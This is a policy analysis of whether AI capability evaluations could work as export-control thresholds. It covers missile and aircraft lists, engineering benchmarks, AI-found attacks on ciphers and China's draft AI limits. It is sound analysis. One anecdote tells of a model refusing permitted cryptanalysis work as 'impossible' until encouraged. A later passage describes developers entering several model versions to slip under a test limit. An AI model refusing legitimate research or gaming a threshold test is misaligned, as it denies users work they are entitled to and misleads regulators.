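A rocket has no single range, because it flies further with a lighter load. The MTCR therefore tells governments to take account of the ability to trade one for the other. An invented example shows how this works:

| Payload | Range |
|---|---|
| 700 kg (the manufacturer's specification) | 250 km |
| 600 kg | 280 km |
| 500 kg | 315 km |

The specified range is 50 kilometres short of the limit, but the same rocket can carry 500 kilograms to 315 kilometres, so it belongs to Category I. In a similar example from the handbook, a launcher sold for putting small satellites into orbit might be able to send more than 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres, even though no customer would use it that way.

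The definition of range prevents other ways of understating a system's ability. Governments assume full tanks and no wind. They use the trajectory that takes a rocket furthest or, for an uncrewed aircraft, the one-way distance at the most fuel-efficient speed and height. They ignore operating restrictions and the reach of the radio link. A surveillance drone that must return home and can be controlled only within 150 kilometres of its operator could still have a range of 1,000 kilometres under this definition.

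AI evaluators use similar reasoning when they test a model with its refusals switched off and the best available tools. A developer's safeguards, like the drone's radio link, limit how people use an ability that the system still has. But an engineer can calculate a rocket's maximum range from its design, while a model's measured ability can rise after testing if users find better prompts.

The MTCR handbook says that changing the amount of fuel, or "other modifications", could take a system beyond its specification, but the definition of range does not say how much modification a government should assume. AI evaluators have the same difficulty with models whose weights anyone can download, because they have to decide how much further training a buyer might do.

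### Uncrewed aircraft

Uncrewed aircraft appear in both the MTCR list and Category 9 of the Wassenaar list:

| List | Uncrewed aircraft covered |
|---|---|
| MTCR, Category I | Those that can carry 500 kg to 300 km |
| MTCR, Category II | Others that can reach 300 km, with any payload |
| MTCR, Category II | Others that can navigate by themselves or fly out of their operator's sight, and have, or are designed to take, a sprayer holding more than 20 litres |
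| Wassenaar, Category 9 | Those designed for controlled flight beyond the operator's unaided sight that can stay up for an hour, or for half an hour if they can also take off and fly steadily in gusts of 46.3 km/h |

Speed helps distinguish a cruise missile from a large surveillance drone, whereas range and payload do not. According to the handbook, cruise missiles typically fly at high subsonic speeds, up to about 900 kilometres an hour, while other uncrewed aircraft tend to fly at 360 to 640. The United States wanted the MTCR to take speed into account but could not get a consensus. In July 2020 it announced it would treat Category I drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as Category II. In September 2025 it said it would review exports of large drones more like those of crewed fighter aircraft. The limit is still on the list, but the United States has greatly reduced its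 effect.

One condition in the sprayer entry, "an autonomous flight control and navigation capability", sounds like an AI capability. The condition sets no standard for how well the aircraft must fly, so a cheap autopilot that follows satellite waypoints would probably meet it.

Another MTCR entry covers software specially designed or modified to operate a converted crewed aircraft without a pilot, if the aircraft can fly 300 kilometres. An AI pilot built for such a conversion would probably need a licence however well it flew. The threshold is the aircraft's range, so applying it doesn't require testing the AI.

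### Engines and simulation software

Some Category 9 entries set thresholds for controlling knowledge. One covers the technology required to make turbine blades that are made from certain alloys and last more than 400 hours at 1,000°C under a stress of 200 megapascals. Testing whether a model can supply that technology would raise the same problems as testing its knowledge of the nickel alloys for turbine discs.

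One of the other Category 9 entries on simulation software covers programs that model the flow of gas through an engine in detail, but only if someone has validated them with wind tunnel or flight test data. An unvalidated program may produce a convincing but wrong picture of the flow. A program that an AI model wrote from scratch would not meet this entry until someone had compared its output with real measurements, which requires a wind tunnel, an aircraft or access to someone else's data.

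The MTCR also covers software specially designed to simulate Category I systems and their main parts. It sets no accuracy threshold for this software. General engineering software and chatbots do not meet that description.

### Tests of aviation knowledge

*Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026) tested 44 models on 300 multiple-choice questions about airport ground operations, international and American aviation rules, and general aviation knowledge. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 82.7%. A small group of aviation professionals scored about 95% in an informal quiz at a conference. The much older GPT-3.5 Turbo had scored 64% on an earlier version of the questions, so years of rapid progress in AI added less than 20 percentage points.

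The questions measure knowledge of published procedures more than engineering ability. The models did worst on American regulations, with an average failure rate of 53%, partly because of errors in the answer key. Nearly all the models disagreed with the key on some questions, and Brooker and Hughes found that it was wrong on two of them. They intend the test for companies that want to use AI in ordinary aviation business, and an export control official would learn almost nothing from a perfect score.

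*LLM Evaluation Based on Aerospace Manufacturing Expertise* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) came closer to controlled work. The team, mostly from the Chinese aircraft maker Chengdu Aircraft Industrial Group, had an AI model write 2,480 questions from textbooks on assembly, materials and structural steel. Each question had six options, and more than one could be correct. A model gained a point for each correct option it chose and lost three for each wrong one, because a confident mistake in a factory can be expensive.

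The best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose exactly the right options on 50.75% of the questions, scoring 43% on materials and 53% on assembly. The models tested are now about two years old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The scoring method is more useful. A test for export controls could also penalise wrong answers, since an engineer who has to check every suggestion gets less help than the raw success rate implies. But experts reviewed only a sample of about 300 questions, and all the questions came from books that a buyer could read.

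### Tests that use a simulator

*AstroMind* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark about spacecraft behaviour that uses simulated physics. It contains 399 questions about 133 scenarios with noisy observations and conflicting reports. Models had to work out what a spacecraft was doing, estimate quantities such as its change in speed, and judge whether it threatened another satellite.

The tests covered only models with downloadable weights and no more than 32 billion parameters, since a satellite could not carry the hardware for a larger one. Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, identified the purpose of a manoeuvre 68% of the time. Another Alibaba model, QwQ, had a median error of zero on the numerical questions, but the marking software could extract a usable number from only 60 of its 241 answers. QwQ often seemed to have repeated figures from the question.

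The skills AstroMind tests have clear military uses, such as recognising preparations for an attack on a satellite. But these are an intelligence analyst's skills, and a model could score well without being able to help anyone build a spacecraft.

Design tests are more like the MTCR's range and payload limit, because they measure the performance of what the model designs. In *LLMs for Engineering* (2025), Toby Simonds connected models to a simulator for high-powered hobby rockets. The models had to design one rocket to reach a chosen altitude and another to land near a chosen point. Leading general-purpose models began with good designs but made poor use of the simulator's feedback, and they stopped improving before they matched human experts. After Simonds trained a small model with 7 billion parameters on the simulator's scores, it did better than both the leading models and the experts.

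That result fits a lesson that the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) draws from the history of deep learning. According to the paper, deep learning will solve any challenge in which people can measure success, given enough computing power and data. A simulator can score thousands of designs an hour, so simulated performance is likely to improve faster than abilities that depend on slow, expensive flight tests.

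Running professional simulation software is a separate skill. For *FEABench* (2025), Nayantara Mudur and colleagues asked models to set up problems in a commercial program that calculates heat, stress and other physical effects. With the best method, 88% of the model's instructions ran without an error. But a simulation that runs can still give a wrong answer, for example if the model described the wrong material or left out a source of heat.

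### From the simulator to the air

The American military research agency DARPA has tried to move AI piloting from a simulator to a real aircraft. In August 2020 an AI pilot beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. The simulator gave the AI perfect information about its opponent's position, which a real aircraft's sensors cannot provide. AI pilots first flew a modified F-16 in December 2022 and faced a crewed F-16 in September 2023. DARPA reported that its teams had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

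The simulator was still valuable, since the AI could practise there without risk to anyone. But in 2020 an official could not have predicted from the 5–0 score how the same software would fly a real aircraft. The teams needed three years, a specially modified jet and safety pilots to find out.

The first flight of the European Ariane 5 rocket, in June 1996, shows how a simulation can leave out the part that fails. The rocket's guidance software came from the older Ariane 4 and could not handle Ariane 5's higher horizontal speed. The rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into the flight. Investigators found that engineers had tested the overall system with simulated output from the guidance unit instead of the unit itself.

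A sound design can also fail because of manufacturing problems. SpaceX's first rocket, Falcon 1, failed on its first three launches between 2006 and 2008. On the first launch, a corroded nut caused a fuel leak. On the third, a little leftover thrust pushed the first stage into the second after they separated. A model that correctly predicted the rocket's ideal range would not have helped prevent either failure.

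The MTCR list is evidence that governments consider physical testing important. It covers stands for testing rocket engines with a thrust above 68 kilonewtons (enough to lift about 7 tonnes), wind tunnels for speeds of Mach 0.9 or more, and chambers that shake equipment under the conditions of high-altitude flight. It also covers gyroscopes, accelerometers and flight controls. Members agreed to many of these controls when simulators were much cruder. Better simulation has probably reduced the number of tests that an experienced team needs, but the team still needs real measurements to check the simulator against.

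Simulated performance is better evidence of uplift for a state with wind tunnels and flight records than for a group starting from nothing, because the state can correct the simulator's errors and already knows how to build the design, though it may also need an AI model's help least.

Evaluators could measure the gap between simulation and flight with small, harmless unpowered gliders. They could give an AI model to a randomly chosen half of the student teams, and give every team the same simulator, materials and launcher. Each glider would carry the same small weight across a sports hall. Suppose the simulator predicts an average of 30 metres for the teams with the model and 24 metres for the others, but the gliders fly an average of 22 and 21 metres. The model would have raised simulated distance by 25% and real distance by only about 5%.

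A glider trial would take days instead of the months needed for alloys. It would show whether people can turn a model's advice into an object that flies as predicted. It would not test engines, heating or guidance, so a large effect on gliders would not prove that the model could help with a missile.

### What governments test

Government laboratories have the wind tunnels, flight data and specialists that most benchmark writers lack. In November 2024 the United States set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, whose first members included the Defense Department and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories. Its planned subjects included "conventional military capabilities" as well as nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, published by the Commerce Department's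 National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

The taskforce continued after the change of administration. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) now leads it, and NIST said in May 2026 that more than ten agencies were taking part. The taskforce does not appear to have published any test of whether models can help design missiles or military aircraft. Such tests may exist in secret, since other governments could learn from detailed results which weapons problems a model can solve.

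Publication became harder in 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that CAISI was expanding its testing work with companies. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported in June, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also says that the administration stopped the reports. Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter urging two White House officials to let the center publish its research. CAISI and its British counterpart still published their assessment of Kimi K3 in July.

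The government's newer testing system concentrates on cyber attack. Under the June 2026 executive order, officials are building a classified benchmark for models' cyber capabilities. The head of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The White House had still not released its voluntary testing framework by 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported.

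The federation argues that nobody outside the agencies can catch mistakes in such a system. It proposes independent checks by federally funded research centres that already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. One of its examples, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, has decades of experience in missile defence and could probably also assess tests of rocket or aircraft design, subjects that the executive order's benchmark does not cover.

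## What could be measured in cryptography?

Export control lists cover both ciphers and the tools for breaking them. The entry on ciphers sets exact limits, but AI models hardly change who can make one. AI has advanced fastest at breaking ciphers, and the entry covering that contains no numbers. Tests are also more realistic in cryptography than in materials science or aerospace, because a program that recovers a key in a test can do the same outside it, without physical equipment such as a furnace or a wind tunnel.

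### Limits on making ciphers

A cipher scrambles a message using a key, which is a number. Each extra bit of key length doubles the number of possible keys. In a symmetric cipher, the sender and receiver share one secret key. In a public-key cipher, the receiver publishes one key and keeps a related one secret, and an attacker has to solve a hard mathematical problem to find the secret key.

The Wassenaar Arrangement sets these limits in Category 5, Part 2:

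| Kind of cipher | Controlled size |
|---|---|
| Symmetric, such as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) | Keys longer than 56 bits |
| Public-key, based on factoring large numbers, such as RSA | Numbers longer than 512 bits |
| Public-key, based on elliptic curves | Longer than 112 bits |
| Public-key, designed to withstand quantum computers | Any size |

The first three limits differ in bit length but take an attacker roughly the same amount of work. Trying every 56-bit key takes 2⁵⁶ attempts, or about 72 million billion. The number of steps in the best general attack on an elliptic curve is about 2 to the power of half the curve's length in bits, so a 112-bit curve also takes about 2⁵⁶ steps. Factoring a 512-bit number is roughly as hard.

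Member states agreed to add the last row in December 2018. It covers three families of "post-quantum" ciphers, identified by the mathematical problem they rely on. One listed example, SIKE, remained on the list after researchers broke it in 2022 in about an hour on an ordinary computer. A minimum key length would not have solved this problem, because the flaw was in SIKE's design.

The entry applies only to cryptography that keeps data confidential. It excludes digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, however strong they are.

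### How availability wore the limits down

In the early 1990s the United States treated most encryption as military equipment. From 1992 it gave quick approval to mass-market software with 40-bit keys, so Netscape sold one version of its web browser at home and a much weaker one abroad. The limits then loosened in steps:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 1996 | The United States moves commercial encryption to its dual-use list and allows 56-bit exports for two years by companies that promise to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys |
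| December 1998 | Wassenaar frees symmetric ciphers up to 56 bits, and mass-market products up to 64 bits |
| January 2000 | The United States allows exports of retail products with any key length, after a one-time review |
| December 2000 | Wassenaar drops the 64-bit limit for mass-market products |

The availability of encryption abroad did much to undermine US export controls. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread overseas. In June 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 cryptographic products from 35 countries outside the United States, and American companies were losing customers to these products.

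The permitted ciphers were also too weak to be worth buying. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. Wassenaar adopted 56 bits as its threshold five months later. Researchers factored a 512-bit number in 1999 and used a cluster of PlayStation 3 consoles to solve a 112-bit elliptic curve problem in 2009.

Encryption weakened to meet export rules remained a security risk long after the rules changed. Many web servers still accepted 512-bit keys in 2015, when researchers showed that an attacker could trick some browsers into using one. Breaking the key cost about $100 in rented computing.

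Wassenaar has kept the 56-, 512- and 112-bit limits since 1998, while raising the limit for computers many times. It could leave them unchanged because the mass-market exclusion removes most products from the entry. Like the general exemption for software, the exclusion covers products on open sale that customers can install themselves, but it also requires that customers cannot easily change the cryptography and that the exporter gives the authorities technical details if they ask. It covers a phone with a messaging app but not a custom encryption device for a foreign ministry.

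An export control official would learn very little from an evaluation of whether AI models can make strong ciphers. Nearly any current model can write a program that encrypts data with a 256-bit key, because free software libraries already include ciphers that use one. Inventing a new cipher is harder, but a buyer has no reason to want one when the existing ciphers are free and experts have spent decades trying to break them.

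### The entry for codebreaking tools

A separate Wassenaar entry covers equipment "designed or modified" to perform "cryptanalytic functions", which are meant to defeat cryptography and obtain secrets such as keys, passwords or the original text. The entry sets no minimum speed, success rate or cipher strength, so it can apply to a tool that guesses passwords for office documents as well as to a machine that decrypts diplomatic messages.

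The mass-market exclusion does not apply to this entry, but the public-domain exemption does. It exempts well-known password-cracking programs such as John the Ripper, which anyone can download, from control.

General chatbots aren't designed to break ciphers, so most models would fall outside the main wording. A related software entry is broader because it covers software "performing or simulating the functions of" the listed equipment. A government could argue that a model does this if it can break a cipher when asked. An attack program the model writes is a much clearer case because it has no other use.

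### From puzzles to research ciphers

Researchers used machine learning in codebreaking before they used chatbots. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) traces one line of work to 2019, when Aron Gohr trained a neural network to spot patterns in the output of a small cipher called Speck. In 2022 Emily Wenger and colleagues tried a similar approach on learning with errors, the lattice problem behind several post-quantum ciphers. In this problem, the attacker sees many equations whose answers are all slightly wrong and has to find the secret numbers that produced them. The team trained a network to predict the answers, then worked out the secret from its predictions. This worked only on small problems whose secrets were mostly zeros, which are far easier than those in real use.

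Each of those networks learned one narrow problem. Language models can read a cipher's specification and write an attack, but early tests hardly measured this ability. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) used nine ciphers and codes. A patient amateur could solve seven of them, including Morse code and the Caesar cipher, and nobody expected a chatbot to break the other two, the RSA and AES standards. Such a test omits problems of intermediate difficulty, where most research takes place.

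*CryptanalysisBench*, published in July 2026, fills much of that gap. Most of its 191 tasks use ciphers and related schemes submitted to competitions run by the US standards agency NIST. Experts already knew of practical attacks on 49 of them. For nearly all of the other 142, the researchers found no published practical attack, so they also made three weakened versions of each.

A model gets the scheme's source code and two hours to write an attack program. The checking software then runs that program against new secrets, which it keeps on a separate system. In some tasks the program only has to tell two cases apart, so a guess would be right half the time. There it must win at least 17 of 20 rounds, which guessing would achieve about once in a thousand tries. A model gets credit if either of two attempts works:

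| Model | Known practical attack | Easiest weakened version | Hardest weakened version | Full strength, no known practical attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 65.3% | 14.3% | 8.5% | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.5% | 22.1% | 7.0% | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.5% | 17.1% | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.5% | 19.3% | 8.5% | 7.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.7% | 35.7% | 16.9% | 8.9% |

Between them, the models broke 14 schemes at full strength (last column), but only two of those successes exploited flaws in the design itself. Ten exploited bugs in the sample code, and two exploited gaps in the written specification. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found one of the two design attacks, which recovers the whole key of SpoC, a scheme from an earlier NIST competition. As far as the researchers know, no person had reported this attack before.

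With 16 hours per task instead of two, Mythos 5 broke 47 of the 49 schemes with known attacks, up from 42. In most cases where the extra time made the difference, it had found the weakness within two hours and needed the remaining time to build or run the attack.

Some models may have reproduced published attacks from their training data. To check for this, the researchers included AIMer, a Korean signature scheme, because its main attack appeared in May 2026, after that data ended. No model reproduced that attack, though several found simpler ones that worked under easier conditions.

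Fluri and colleagues could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because the models' safeguards blocked the work. They had access to Mythos 5 through co-authors at Anthropic. An official who relied on outside testers would face the same obstacle. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models since then. The benchmark measures only attacks that can be run with a feasible amount of computation, but much cryptography research concerns attacks that nobody can run yet.

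### Counting an attack in bits

Cryptographers already have a unit for such attacks. If the best attack on a cipher takes 2ⁿ operations, they say the cipher has n bits of security. An improvement is then easy to express:

bits saved = log₂(old cost ÷ new cost)

A small improvement to an attack on a cipher can matter more to the cipher's users than a large one if it makes the attack practical. Suppose a model cuts the best published attack on a cipher from 2¹²⁸ operations to 2¹⁰⁰. This 28-bit reduction makes the attack about 268 million times faster, but a machine performing a billion billion operations a second would still need about 40,000 years. If another model cuts an attack from 2⁹⁰ operations to 2⁸⁰, the reduction is only 10 bits, but the same machine would finish in two weeks instead of 39 years.

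Real results show the same pattern. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported several attacks that Mythos Preview had found:

| Target | Earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, the small version of a proposed signature scheme | 2⁶⁴ operations | 2³⁸ operations |
| AES with 7 of its 10 rounds of scrambling | Best of its kind | 200 to 800 times faster |
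| LEA, a cipher for small devices, with 13 of its 24 rounds | 2⁸⁶ operations | Under an hour on a desktop computer |

The HAWK attack saved 26 bits and the AES attack about 8 to 10. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green considered the HAWK result much more important because HAWK had a real chance of becoming a standard and probably no longer does. The AES attack would still take 2⁸⁹ operations and does not affect the full cipher.

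A control threshold would therefore need at least three conditions. For example, an entry might cover a model that has found an attack that saves at least 10 bits, takes no more than 2⁸⁰ operations, and works against the full version of a widely used cipher. None of the results in the table would meet all three. The attack on HAWK-256 meets the first two, but nobody uses HAWK-256. Without the minimum saving, the entry would cover a model that merely repeated a known attack on an obsolete cipher. The limit on operations is needed because of the 40,000 years mentioned earlier.

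Wide use is the hardest of the three to define. A regime could limit the entry to ciphers that NIST or another standards body has approved, which an exporter could look up. That would leave out a company's private cipher even if millions of its devices used it.

Even the number of operations can be an incomplete measure of an attack. The new AES attack needs its victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, far more than the 2⁸⁹ operations the attacker then performs. *CryptanalysisBench* lists an older attack that takes 2⁹⁹ operations but only 2⁹⁷ messages. The new attack therefore needs about 1,000 times fewer operations than the older one, but about 250 times as many messages. An entry would also have to specify the number of messages and the amount of memory, much as the machine tool entry specifies the method of measurement.

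An evaluation's findings also depend on the effort put into it. Each of the two main results cost about $100,000 in computing, and a two-hour test would have missed both. Mythos Preview at first refused to look for a better attack on AES on the grounds that the task was impossible, and started only after a researcher sent a few encouraging messages.

According to Anthropic, the model took about a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers then spent nearly a month checking it. The HAWK attack was easier to check because anyone could run the program against a weakened version of HAWK that its designers had published as a challenge. An export control test would be far more reliable for attacks that can be checked by running them, but once an attack on a widely used cipher is practical to run, it may soon cause damage.

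### The December 2026 findings

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, and urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move to post-quantum ciphers immediately. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid. The NCSC had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to use it.

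Three days after the NSA's warning, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Each company had found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies did not name any cipher or disclose their methods, but they moved up the switch to post-quantum ciphers in their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027.

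These findings are separate from work Anthropic had published on 30 November about a quantum attack on certain lattices. That attack would need quantum computers far beyond any that exist.

Nobody outside the companies and a few agencies can say how many bits the secret findings save, or how much computation the attacks still need. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. If that is right, the attacks may take closer to "two weeks" than to "40,000 years", at least for someone with a very large data centre.

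Official advice is mixed on urgency. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) warns organisations that cryptography is developing faster than they are used to. Yet the agency kept its end-of-2030 deadline for moving the highest-priority systems to post-quantum cryptography. One reason may be that about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, according to Whitehouse.

### Whether to slow the research

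Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to a Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The report relies on two unnamed people. VandeHei also describes a request to pause but says it is unclear whether every company agreed.

The same two people told Reuters that the NSA was considering further rules. These might require people in the AI industry to have a US security clearance for sensitive cryptography work, give the agency the first look at significant findings, and limit how far paying customers could use AI models to find weaknesses in ciphers. Reuters could not establish whether these would be legal requirements or who would enforce them.

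Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who helped found modern cryptography, argues that researchers should not slow their search for attacks on ciphers, though they should warn the people responsible for a cipher before publishing an attack on it (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). Her reasons are that ciphers earn trust by surviving attempts to break them, and that a pause in American laboratories would not stop anyone else. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which the article discloses.

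The best argument for a pause is that it would prevent new attacks from being developed and then stolen. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the research. But the weaknesses are already in the ciphers, and one of Reuters' sources noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The source also said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months. A pause of that length would use up most of the lead without fixing any systems, unless defenders used the time to replace the cipher. Someone would have to tell them which cipher to replace, so Goldwasser's approach seems better.

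Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, told Reuters that no country could "maintain a monopoly over math". The failure of limits on strong ciphers in the 1990s partly supports this claim. Those limits failed because foreigners could write their own ciphers, and foreign researchers can also look for attacks. But governments have a better reason to restrict new attacks than they had to restrict ciphers, because wide access to strong ciphers made most people safer and wide access to a new attack would not.

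### Three obstacles to a threshold

A saving in bits is measured against the best earlier attack, which the public may not know. In the 1970s IBM designed the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard to resist differential cryptanalysis, a technique that IBM and the NSA kept secret. Academics published it only around 1990. If a model had rediscovered it in 1985, academics would have seen a large saving, while the NSA would have seen none. A control list would have to use the best published attack as its baseline, since exporters could not consult any other.

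Secret findings create a second problem, because a company would have to prove to a licensing officer that its model had or had not crossed the limit. For attacks that are practical to run, the government could partly solve this by publishing encrypted messages and asking the company to decrypt them, which would prove that an attack works without revealing how. The December findings may require too much computation to demonstrate this way, so an official would need to read the method. Governments could not share that method at Wassenaar, just as they could not share the transcripts of other sensitive tests.

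The last obstacle is specific to mathematics. A metallurgist who uses a model to design an alloy may need its help again with the next batch, but an attack on a cipher needs to be found only once. After that, a short program can carry it out, and a buyer doesn't need the model. Licensing the model would then be too late, and the government would have to control the program or the written method instead. The codebreaking entry may already cover both, but only until someone publishes them. The discovery also affects later scores. Now that the 2³⁸ attack on HAWK-256 is public, a second model that finds the same attack saves no bits, even if it is just as capable as the first.

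## Could an evaluation score work as a control parameter?

To serve as a control parameter, a score would need to be something an exporter can determine before a sale, and it would need to remain a good guide to the ability that worries governments even after developers know the limit. A lathe's repeatability meets both conditions. None of the four export control regimes has adopted such a score for AI models, but in October 2026 China published a draft that comes close.

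### China's draft limits

The AI entries that China added to its export catalogue in 2020 include no performance figures. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 more AI technologies and took comments until 15 November (商务部, 2026). Until the new catalogue takes effect, companies must register before they transfer any of these technologies abroad.

荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, lists the proposed limits. A company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large AI model that meets any one of these conditions:

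- at least 10²⁶ operations of computation, the figure in the abandoned American Diffusion Rule;
- at least 2 trillion parameters;
- a place among the ten most capable models in the world.

AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools, have their own limits. Again, meeting one is enough:

| Ability | Draft limit |
|---|---|
| Planning | Breaks a task into 20 or more steps with at least 80% accuracy, and completes at least 90% of the steps |
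| Working together | Runs 60 or more agents at once, in no more than twice the time one agent needs, with at least 85% consistency |
| Using tools | Works with 200 or more outside tools, picks the right one at least 90% of the time, and succeeds at least 90% of the time when it combines three or more |

Another set of limits covers agents for fast-changing situations. These agents must meet several conditions together, including making decisions within 200 milliseconds and outperforming 90% of people on standard game benchmarks.

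These limits are closer to capability thresholds than anything in the American rules, but exporters would struggle to apply them because 荣 specifies no test tasks, time limit or rule for uncertain results. An agent that completes 90% of the 20 steps needed to plan a holiday would score the same as one that completes 90% of the 20 steps needed to break into a network. The 90% figure is also less demanding than it looks, because an agent that succeeds independently at each step 90% of the time completes all 20 only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the time.

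The top-ten condition never needs updating, and it takes some account of foreign availability, since ten better models already exist if a model ranks eleventh. But a developer cannot know a model's rank in advance, and a competitor's release can change it at any time. Size is a poor substitute for rank, because 荣 reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks among the top ten with 1.6 trillion parameters, too few to meet the size condition.

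Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. Only ERNIE 5.0 would clearly need a licence, because the draft exempts technology that is already public and the others have published weights. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry also plans nearly automatic licences for open-source releases. Installing a restricted model abroad would count as an export, but access over the internet would not (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). A Chinese company could therefore avoid most of the control by publishing its model's weights, even though nobody can recall them once they are published.

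### Three ways to write an entry

The following entries are illustrations, invented to compare three designs. No government has proposed them.

> **Illustrative listed-item entry.** An AI model that, in at least 8 of 10 attempts, supplies the "technology" "required" to produce the alloys in entry 1.C.4. Information in the public domain does not count.

> An illustrative **uplift entry** would cover any AI model that raises the share of people who complete a specified reference task by more than 20 percentage points, compared with people who have the internet and the best freely downloadable model.

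> An illustrative **sealed-test entry** would control any AI model that solves more than 35% of the tasks in the current edition of a specified secret test, under the conditions in the technical notes.

The table compares them against Wassenaar's four selection criteria:

| Criterion | Listed-item entry | Uplift entry | Sealed-test entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign availability | Ignores it: a model counts even if free foreign models do as well | Allows for it through the comparison group | Ignores it unless states adjust the limit |
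| Effective control | Slow: someone has to make the alloy first | Slow: a trial takes months | Fast: a result can come within days |
| Clear and objective specification | Poor: experts must judge each answer | Fair: anyone can count successes, but they depend on who takes part | Good for the score, poor for what the score means |
| Overlap | High if the item comes from the missile or nuclear lists | Depends on the task | Depends on the field: a rocket test would overlap with the MTCR |

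All three designs share a weakness on effective control, because a model's weights cross borders as a file.

The listed-item entry has the advantage that governments already agree the alloy is sensitive. It also depends on what a model can supply, which avoids the problem that a general-purpose model's weights are rarely "required" for any one product. But someone has to decide whether each answer would work and whether it was already public. Ten attempts are also too few, because a model with a true success rate of 70% has a 38% chance of reaching 8 out of 10.

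The larger difficulty is the length of the control list. Suppose the test wrongly flags a harmless model 1% of the time. If Wassenaar wrote an entry like this for each of its 1,000 or so dual-use items, the model would set off about ten false alarms and almost certainly need a licence. A regime would have to limit such entries to the handful of items for which a model's help matters most.

The uplift entry is the most direct measure of what governments care about, but the result depends on the comparison group. Suppose 20% of people succeed at the reference task with the internet alone, 45% with the best free model and 50% with the new model. The new model's uplift is 30 percentage points over the internet alone but only 5 over the free model. A licence requirement based on the 30-point figure would hurt the exporter and deny buyers very little.

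Measuring uplift precisely is also expensive. In a trial with 40 pairs of people in each group, success rates of 20% and 50% give an uplift of 30 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10 to 50, which includes the 20-point limit. Narrowing the margin to 5 points either way would take about 630 pairs in each group. At the roughly $15,000 a pair estimated for the solder trial, testing one model would cost about $19 million.

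### How many tasks a sealed test needs

A sealed test costs far less per model, but it has sampling error too. Suppose it has 60 tasks and a model solves 24 of them, or 40%, against the limit of 35%. The 60 tasks are a sample of all those the evaluators could have set, and a different 60 would have given a different score. The standard error is:

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.4 × 0.6/60) = 0.063, or 6.3 percentage points

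Here p is the score and n is the number of tasks. The Wilson method, which suits small samples, gives a 95% interval of about 29% to 53%, so the model's underlying success rate could easily be above or below the limit.

To get within a margin d either way, the test needs this many tasks:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d² = 3.84 × 0.24/0.05² ≈ 370

Halving the margin to 2.5 points would take four times as many tasks, or about 1,475. Among the tests in the three fields, FrontierMat has 330 problems and CryptanalysisBench has 191. Running the same 60 tasks many times averages out the model's inconsistency between attempts, but it doesn't reduce the error that comes from which tasks the evaluators happened to choose.

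The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, and related tasks provide less information. If the 370 tasks come in groups of ten, each based on the same alloy or cipher, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the test provides only as much information as 370/(1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 132, independent tasks. Matching 370 independent tasks would take more than 1,000 tasks grouped this way.

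Developers could also get around the limit by testing repeatedly. A model with an underlying success rate of 40% has about a one-in-four chance of solving 21 or fewer of 60 fresh tasks, for a score of 35% or less. A company that entered five nearly identical versions would have better than a three-in-four chance that at least one scored low enough to avoid control. The rules would have to combine the results of similar versions or count only the first.

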